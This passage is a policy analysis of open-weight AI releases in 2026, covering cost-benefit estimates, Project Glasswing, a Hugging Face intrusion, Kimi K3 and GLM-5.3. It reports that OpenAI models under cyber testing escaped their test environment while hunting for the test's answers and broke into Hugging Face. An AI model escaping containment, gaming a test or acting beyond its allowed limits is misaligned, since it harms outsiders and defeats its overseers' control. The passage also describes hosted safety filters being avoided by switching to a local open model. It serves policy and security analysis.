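Much of the saving is also a transfer from sellers to buyers. Suppose GPT-4.1 costs OpenAI $0.40 per million tokens to run, an invented figure, and Qwen's price of $0.18 just covers its running costs. A customer who switches saves $1.82, but OpenAI loses $1.60 of profit, so the net saving is only $0.22, or 12% of what the customer saves. If every switch were like this, the $24.8 billion would shrink to about $3 billion. A government may still prefer customers to have the money. Lower prices also encourage new uses, a real gain that Nagle and Yue's simulation leaves out.

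The cybercrime baseline also includes transfers, since most of the $200 billion that individuals lose goes to criminals. An analyst can reasonably refuse to count a thief's gain as a benefit, but should then explain why OpenAI's lost profit doesn't count as a cost.

The two estimates also have different baselines. Anterola and colleagues compare against a world without the model, while Nagle and Yue compare against the closed models that people were already paying for. Neither estimate covers what customers would gain from open weights if the developer offered the same model cheaply on its own servers. Some of the saving probably depends on openness, because hosting companies compete to offer an open model at the lowest price. DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 hosts, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. But Nagle and Yue note that customers could get part of the saving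 by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

Both estimates leave out several benefits, including research, privacy and the pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones. Nagle and Yue think the value of shared knowledge and of adapting open models could exceed the savings they measured. If so, their figure is too low for the total benefits of openness, even though it is too high for the savings from a new release.

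Subtracting the added harm from the savings can favour either side, depending on which published figures an advocate picks. With the lowest baseline for cybercrime, open weights add $13.6 billion of harm compared with public hosted access. That is less than the $24.8 billion customers could save, but at least 11 times what they actually save.

### What an estimate for one release would need

A valid dollar estimate for a particular model would need:

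- one alternative for both harm and benefit, such as the same model on the developer's servers with safety filters
- a list of the models that customers and criminals can already use
- a forecast of how many people will switch to the new model, based on what users of earlier open models did
- savings in real resources, plus the value of new uses, with transfers shown separately
- a price, or at least a plausible range, for research, privacy and competition
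- measurements of how often criminals get past filters and identity checks, and of how much more harm they do when they hold the weights
- the help that the model gives defenders, over the same months or years as the harm
- an explicit value for each life, if attacks on hospitals or power stations could kill people
- ranges for every input, carried through to the final answer

Developers could collect some of this data now. They know, for example, how often they block suspicious accounts. It is harder to find out how much more harm criminals do with open weights, because developers can't monitor what criminals do with them. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI-written code in samples of malicious software, following what criminals say about AI tools in their forums, and tracking changes in the workforce of fraud operations. These signs could show whether criminals are using AI,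 but not how much harm the open weights added.

The estimated net value may still be a range that includes zero. If a release adds between $1 billion and $3 billion a year in benefits and between $0.5 billion and $6 billion a year in harm, its net value is between −$5 billion and +$2.5 billion a year.

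## Withholding Claude Mythos Preview and the cost to defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and build working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. This made misuse less likely, but most of the people who protect computers could not use the model.

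Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so with Mythos Preview it was deciding how widely to offer hosted access. It could have reached many more defenders, at some risk, without publishing any weights. Evidence that withholding the model hurt defenders therefore doesn't by itself support releasing weights.

### Who got access, and what they fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to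 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with help from an older Claude model. The update does not give the number of the 10,000 flaws that the partners had fixed. Anthropic held back most details because describing a flaw before users install the fix would help attackers.

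Better figures exist for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software with its models and privately reports flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) published those for November. Both sets of totals include flaws of every severity.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
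|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 additional flaws a month while maintainers fixed about 100 a month, and the backlog tripled. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because Anthropic misses some that maintainers make without announcing them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed duplicate reports before the November count, so the two counts are not fully comparable.

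The main shortage is of people to check and fix flaws. In May a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By November outside firms had checked whether the flaws were real for only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

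These figures partly support Anthropic's decision. If everyone had received Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have searched the same software while maintainers were still working through their reports. Wider access would also have produced more reports than fixes, except where defenders could repair their own code. But withholding a model doesn't stop other people from finding the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck warns that attackers may find and use some of them before Anthropic reports them.

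### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. It made a similarly large jump in cyber ability in April, according to the UK AI Security Institute's study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research group Epoch AI notes that some people thought the danger of Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and launched without a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence about the risk of releasing weights, because OpenAI hosted the model and kept its weights closed.

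Open models took longer to catch up. In June the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. AISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and so did *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On AISI's simulations of long attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the four-month gap with Opus 4.6 gave defenders less time to prepare.

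On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives earlier scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted partners for two weeks before publishing the weights. An open model with a comparable CyberGym score was therefore available less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

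One score doesn't show that the two models were equally dangerous, especially since GLM-5.2 had done relatively badly on long attacks. Still, Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai matched Mythos Preview's CyberGym score in about ten weeks. A head start protects people only if defenders install their fixes before attackers get a similar model. Commey expresses this condition as a formula. Five months was plenty of time for Mozilla but too little for many open-source projects.

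### Trading one risk for another

In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which efforts to reduce a health or environmental risk created new ones. The "target risk" is the one officials want to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is one that their action increases. For example, if regulators close a nuclear power station to prevent an accident, the coal plant that replaces it pollutes the air. Graham and Wiener classify these tradeoffs by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

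| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Project Glasswing could cause a risk transfer if attackers move from its well-protected partners to smaller organisations. It could cause a risk transformation if it reduces cyberattacks on the partners but gives one company too much power over everyone else.

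An assessor who uses this method alongside a net assessment can easily count the same effect twice. If publishing a model would help defenders prevent 10 units of harm, those 10 units are both a benefit of release and a countervailing risk of withholding. Counting them under both headings would overstate the case for release by 10 units.

People can also name a countervailing risk for almost any precaution, so each such risk needs evidence of its size. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, describes environmentalists' fear that centring policy on risk analysis holds back regulation. The table lists five countervailing risks of withholding a model like Mythos Preview, each beside the risk of open release that it replaces.

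| Risk of withholding | Who bears it | Risk of open release that it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders outside the programme miss flaws | Smaller organisations and their users | Attackers use the model before fixes are ready |
| The provider or its government cuts off access | Defenders who rely on the model | Nobody can cut off an attacker |
| One company decides whom to protect first | Excluded companies and countries | Nobody can exclude criminals |
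| Somebody steals the weights | The thief's targets | Every attacker can download the weights |
| Defenders depend on foreign open models | Those defenders and their customers | Attackers also get the stronger domestic model |

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had room for about 200 organisations, at most about one in 1,000 of them. Outsiders lose less than that ratio suggests. A dentist whose computer runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, even without using the model that found it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Outsiders who write their own software or investigate attacks on their own systems lose the most.

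In April 2026, the risk of releasing Mythos Preview openly was probably greater than the harm to defenders from withholding it, because an attacker can use a flaw immediately while a defender has to wait for a fix. The comparison became less clear once GLM-5.3 was public, because attackers then had another capable model and withholding Mythos Preview did less to protect defenders.

The danger of relying on one provider became clear in June. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a less restricted model for vetted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It believed the government was worried about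 a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the method minor. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so defenders lost only the newest tools. The control over access that let the government cut off defenders would also let Anthropic cut off an attacker, and publishing the weights would remove both powers. Defenders can protect themselves from a sudden cut-off by keeping a weaker open model as a backup, without anyone publishing the most dangerous one.

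Choosing who gets a model like this is also a form of power. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could take the choice away from one company and, unlike open weights, still keep the model from criminals.

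The risk of theft is a weaker argument for release than it may seem. Theft would give attackers at most what publication would give them. It would be worse than publication in one respect, because the thief would have the model while most defenders would not. Partners use Mythos Preview through servers run by Anthropic and large cloud companies, so adding a partner doesn't require giving it a copy that could be stolen. A determined government might still steal the weights, which is a reason to expect defenders to have a shorter head start against spies than against ordinary criminals.

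### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to systems). The company found no tampering with its public models.

The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face first tried to analyse with leading hosted models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which covers Hugging Face's later report.

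Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It used AI to finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It also wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

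Others drew stronger conclusions. David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission", and that open source was the fastest way to give defenders what attackers already had. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July company statement that he opposed a ban on open weights but thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Hugging Face and Anthropic both stand to gain from their chief executives' positions.

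The evidence supports Amodei and Delangue on different tasks. A defender who finds a flaw in somebody else's software has to wait for a fix, so attackers may benefit first, as Amodei fears. Delangue has the better argument for work like Hugging Face's analysis, which the company could act on at once because the logs and systems were its own.

The investigation didn't need a model as strong as Mythos Preview, however. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a model that Anthropic had released two months before it announced Mythos Preview. The incident therefore shows the value of having some capable open model, but it doesn't show that developers should publish their most dangerous ones.

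It also shows how American defenders can come to depend on a Chinese developer. Z.ai can't switch off a downloaded copy or see what Hugging Face does with it, but a hidden weakness in the model's weights would be hard to detect. New versions may also stop coming. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* mentions reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its most capable systems and that Washington may restrict Chinese open models. An American open model about as capable as GLM-5.2 would reduce this dependence without giving attackers much they don't already have.

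Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with most of their refusals turned off, and the models escaped the test environment while looking for the test's answers. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Anterola and colleagues had assumed that a model used only by its developer's staff would add almost no cybercrime. The intrusion shows that a model can harm outsiders even if nobody outside the company can use it, though this wasn't a crime for profit.

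### Whether vetted access could replace open weights

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, argues that the hosted model could have done Hugging Face's analysis, but its provider couldn't check who was asking. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was studying them, the provider could have made a narrow exception and kept its filters for everyone else. OpenMined builds tools for this kind of proof, so it has a stake in the idea, but the reasoning is sound.

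A simpler form of vetted access already existed in July. Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program that relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security workers. It did not cover Fable, and it required users to let Anthropic retain their data. OpenAI also had a programme for vetted users, but added Hugging Face only after the intrusion. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether it had applied to either programme, so we can't conclude from the incident that vetted access fails defenders who sign up in advance.

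Anthropic has since expanded its programme. In August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it introduced three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). One level, Defense Access, covers investigating attacks and analysing malicious software. Companies, independent researchers and open-source maintainers can all apply for it.

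In principle, this covers the work that the filters blocked in July. But it may not help in an emergency, because a company that applies on the day of an attack may not get an answer in time. To test whether approval is enough, providers could give approved users the logs of past attacks and count how many requests the filters still block. They could also publish how long approval takes and how many applicants they turn away. If approved defenders were rarely refused, open weights would do little to speed up this kind of investigation.

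Even then, open weights would let a company keep its logs in-house and protect it from losing access through no fault of its own. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the June order. A vetted hospital in another country could have had to wait, while one with a downloaded model could have carried on working.

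## Kimi K3 and whether benefits shrink when similar models are already open

Hugging Face could finish its investigation with GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had already published the model's weights. Once people have one good open model, publishing a similar one adds little danger and may add little benefit, because criminals and everyone else can already use the first. The question of how much benefit another open model adds became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some US officials wanted to limit American companies' use of Chinese open models.

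### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot offered K3 through its servers from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* notes that K3 also cost far less to use than comparable American models.

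K3 was further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint trial by British and American government testers. In one test, the testers gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measured how far they got towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any program on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

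The testers also ran K3 on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had completed in 6 of 10 attempts. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the result shows only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has got it inside.

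### The limits that officials considered

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived an old argument inside the US government. In 2025 officials had considered four ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models:

- putting Chinese AI developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect have cut Americans off from their models unless they had a licence
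- an official warning about these developers
- an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach
- rules to protect US supply chains, aimed at Chinese open models

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and people who saw China mainly as a security threat had more influence. One of Axios' sources expected the government to rely on its own purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on companies rather than an outright ban.

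Officials now also accused Moonshot of secretly copying Fable 5 through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), although the White House still supported open weights in general. Moonshot denied the accusation. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

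If the accusation is true, limiting a model to hosted access is less of a barrier than it seems. Anthropic never published Fable 5's weights, but it would have helped a competitor build an open model by selling access to Fable 5.

### The open letter

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies responded on 24 July with an open letter that urged the government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text and lists more than 200 signatories, who make four main claims:

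- **Access.** Small companies, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training their own. They can keep the most expensive models for the few problems that need them.
- **Competition.** When many organisations can adapt and run a model, developers, chip makers and cloud companies all have to compete, which lowers costs.
- **Control.** Customers can keep their data, adapt the model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.
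- **Defence.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. More people can also look for weaknesses in an open model and fix them.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The letter contains no estimates of benefit or harm. It defends open weights as a whole, which is reasonable in an argument against banning them. But it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular company should publish one more model, because K3 and its competitors already provide some of the access, competition and control that the signatories describe.

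### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted rules were the right way to deal with improper distillation.

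He disagreed about safety, doubting both that broad access helps defenders more than attackers and that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. His main example was biology. A capable model might soon help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against the virus would take years, even with an effort like the one that produced the COVID-19 vaccines. He wanted developers to test each model before release rather than assume they already knew whether it was safe to release.

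On the proposed limits, he argued that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A rule for businesses would reduce the benefits of K3 without reducing its misuse, because a delivery company would lose access to a cheap model that a criminal gang could still use. Later events support him. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, describes a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Limiting what American companies may use would be very unlikely to stop an attack like that.

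But officials also worried about harm from ordinary business use. The committees warn that a Chinese model's behaviour can differ in ways that standard tests miss, and that companies may come to depend on a supplier that answers to Beijing. A ban could reduce both dangers, and Amodei's point about attackers addresses neither.

Amodei proposed three other measures: stopping the sale and smuggling of advanced chips to China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Chip controls address the danger he fears most, an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so that danger is the same whether or not Chinese companies publish their weights. He accepted that the tests would work only if China took part, but thought it might, since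 AI-made bioweapons threaten China too.

### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was the only leading US developer not to sign the letter. Critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield US companies from competition, so his opposition to one goes against Anthropic's interest. The chip controls and the crackdown on distillation are consistent with that interest, because they would slow down its cheapest competitors.

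The signatories also had plenty to gain. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that run them. Some signatories use Kimi models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. SpaceX has bought Anysphere, which built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, since open models take customers from their hosted ones.

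### What happened to the proposal

By late November the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor punished the companies that make them. In August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing closed models before release. The scheme states that it does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation.

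In November the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced US chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Officials were also considering a rule requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. AsiaOne describes this as an attempt to discourage use of the models without new restrictions.

The House committees went further in their report of 20 November, but its 12 recommendations are only advisory. They want to bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

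China may restrict the models before the United States does. Uren reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting AI technology, including open weights (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Webster thinks Chinese leaders haven't yet decided how to balance openness against control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). They could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, so they presumably considered the risk acceptable.

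### How a rival model changes the sum

In the example at the start, opening a model's weights added 20 units of benefit and 25 of harm compared with hosting it, for a net value of −5. If another company has already opened the weights of a similar model, people can use that model whatever the developer decides. The developer's release then adds only the benefit and harm that the similar model doesn't already bring.

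| The rival already supplies | Benefit left to add | Harm left to add | Net value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 10 of benefit, 12.5 of harm | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 15 of benefit, 24 of harm | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 19 of benefit, 20 of harm | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| All 20 of benefit, all 25 of harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect substitute makes the release harmless and also pointless. A rival that supplies half of the benefit and half of the harm brings the total closer to zero but can't make it positive. The same is true of any rival that removes equal shares of both. The release becomes worthwhile only if the benefit shrinks more slowly than the harm:

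**Net value = 20 × share of benefit left − 25 × share of harm left**

With these numbers, the release is worthwhile only if the share of benefit left is more than 1.25 times the share of harm left. If the rival already supplies 15 of the benefit and 24 of the harm, 25% of the benefit remains but only 4% of the harm, so the release is clearly worthwhile. If it supplies 19 of the benefit and 20 of the harm, only 5% of the benefit remains but 20% of the harm, so the release is not worthwhile.

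Some developers argue that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available, as Google did with Gemma. This argument is incomplete unless it also considers whether those models reduce the benefits that the release adds.

Some developers argue instead that somebody else will soon publish a similar model. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an equally good open model will soon appear anyway. The developer's release then has a 20% chance of doing 5 units of net harm and an 80% chance of making no difference, so its expected value is −1, which is better than −5 but still negative. Two developers could also each publish because they expected the other to, and cause harm that neither would have caused alone.

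### How close the substitutes are

In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which helps show which releases have a close substitute. AISI matched each open model with a closed one that did about equally well on its tests, then compared their release dates. Most of the evidence came from 70 short tasks that each model could try five times. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It hadn't yet tested K3 in this way.

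The gap between open and closed models depends on what is measured. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since the start of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month gap on public tests could actually be nearly eight months. The post also warns that some outside companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

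A company that published a model as good as the best closed ones would therefore give people several months of progress that no open model yet offers, so most of the added benefit and added harm would remain. If the model were half a year behind the best, similar open models would probably already exist, and publishing it would add little benefit or harm.

Two models can also be close substitutes for one task but not another. K3 was near the top in general ability but well behind in hacking. An American open model that matched K3 at office work and Fable 5 at hacking would help most businesses little but give attackers a new capability, much like the table row that ends at −4. A model that matched K3 at everything but came from a company that hospitals and government agencies trusted more would be closer to the row that ends at +4.

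### Why benefits may last

Trust in a model's origin is a good reason for benefits to last, because banks care about it and thieves hardly do. But many businesses seem to care about it less than the House committees would like. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models were the three most used on OpenRouter in October, and that even a US government website had used one from Alibaba. Thomson Reuters also uses an Alibaba model, which it has substantially retrained and runs only on its own systems. An equally good American model would add little for companies already using Chinese ones, but much more for an agency or contractor that can't use Chinese software.

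Government limits on a rival model could make that benefit look misleadingly large. Suppose a Chinese rival supplies 19 units of benefit and 20 of harm, and publishing an American model would add 1 of benefit and 5 of harm, for a score of −4. The government then forbids US companies to use the rival, which cuts its benefit from 19 to 10 but doesn't stop attackers. Publishing the American model now adds 10 of benefit and 5 of harm, for a score of +5. But 9 of those 10 units only replace benefit that the ban removed, so the ban and the release together score −4, the same as the release alone.

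A new open model can also add benefits if its licence is less restrictive than those of similar models. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's licence for K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before they use K3 commercially. When the weights came out, seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A new model with a freer licence might lead to more price competition. It would not give criminals any further advantage, because they can already ignore K3's licence.

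K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes about 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A small model like gpt-oss-20b can therefore still be useful to a clinic, or to a petty fraudster, even when a much better large one is available. The small model is less likely to have dangerous skills, but it also lets the fraudster avoid renting K3 from a host who might notice the fraud.

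A model that works well in Yoruba would still help Yoruba speakers if the existing open models were good only at English and Chinese. It might also help people write convincing scams in Yoruba, but it would add little harm in areas like virology, where an attacker can work in English. Good documentation has a similar advantage, because researchers can learn things from published training data and methods that they couldn't learn from another set of weights alone. Better records would also help companies that don't know which model they are using. The House committees found that developers can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

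Competition is a weaker reason, because some of it would exist without the new release and attackers also benefit from low prices. AISI paid about $85 to run its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the attack. Lower prices would help a customer who needs an ordinary business tool, but they would also help someone who wants to attack a thousand small companies.

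The benefit of a new open model also depends on whether other developers keep releasing theirs. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its computing access outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K3 would remain available but gradually fall behind. A new American open model would then add more benefit and more harm than it would have in July 2026.

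Hedlin gives two more reasons for the United States to publish its own models. American researchers could develop safeguards that are hard to remove and spread them through new releases. The US government would also have more credibility in talks with China about common safety standards if American companies' open models had to meet those standards. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet its standards for performance and safety.

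The argument about safety talks is plausible, since China could see rules that apply only to Chinese models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The argument about safeguards is incomplete, because an attacker who finds an American model hard to modify can download K3 instead. Better safeguards therefore reduce misuse only if Chinese developers adopt them too, and American researchers could share the methods with those developers without publishing a frontier model.

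### Why risks may last

Releasing another model with the same abilities as existing open ones adds some risk, but probably not much. An attacker usually needs only one model. A second one helps if the first won't run on the attacker's machine, or if a hosting company notices what the attacker is doing and closes the account. An attacker who only wants something that works can therefore substitute one similar model for another much more easily than a hospital can, because the hospital has to consider the supplier, the licence and the cost of switching.

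New skills matter more than a higher average score. Moonshot's K3 came out only a month after GLM-5.2, and a developer might have called the two similar, but K3 sometimes finished the simulated attack, while GLM-5.2 usually stalled about a third of the way through. An attack that stalls may do little damage, so a modest improvement in the average score can bring a large increase in harm. The same can be true of benefits, since a model that completes a company's accounts is worth much more than one that stops halfway. A developer therefore needs to compare the new model with the old one on specific harmful and useful tasks, because an overall score can hide a large improvement in either.

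The baseline also rises with each release, as Wallace and colleagues warned. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. If the next two leading open models each gained another six steps, they would reach steps 23 and 29, and the second would slightly pass the best US models of July 2026. Together, the three releases would give everyone an ability that only hosted models had that summer. A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, would show the total harm, but the developer would have to count benefits from the same date. Otherwise, it would compare the harm of three releases with the benefit of one.

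## GLM-5.3 and the choice between fixed limits and case-by-case balancing

A developer or government that doesn't trust its own estimates of benefit and harm can set a red line, which forbids releasing any model that crosses it, whatever the benefits. Otherwise it has to weigh each release separately. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai had to decide whether to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which was close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. It held the weights back for eleven days and then published them. In November, Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework that uses both red lines and case-by-case balancing.

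### Eleven days with partners, then the weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, so it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks to run more security checks. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for partners and verified users. The model's skill was partly the result of Z.ai's own choices, since Axios reports that the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

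The partners had little time. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). noze also reports that by 18 August a disclosure list for the model contained 2,436 vulnerabilities, of which only 53 were public. The rest were under embargo, which usually means that a fix isn't ready or that users haven't had time to install it. In May, maintainers had needed two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw reported by Anthropic, so many flaws on Z.ai's list were probably still open when anyone could download the model and use it to find them again.

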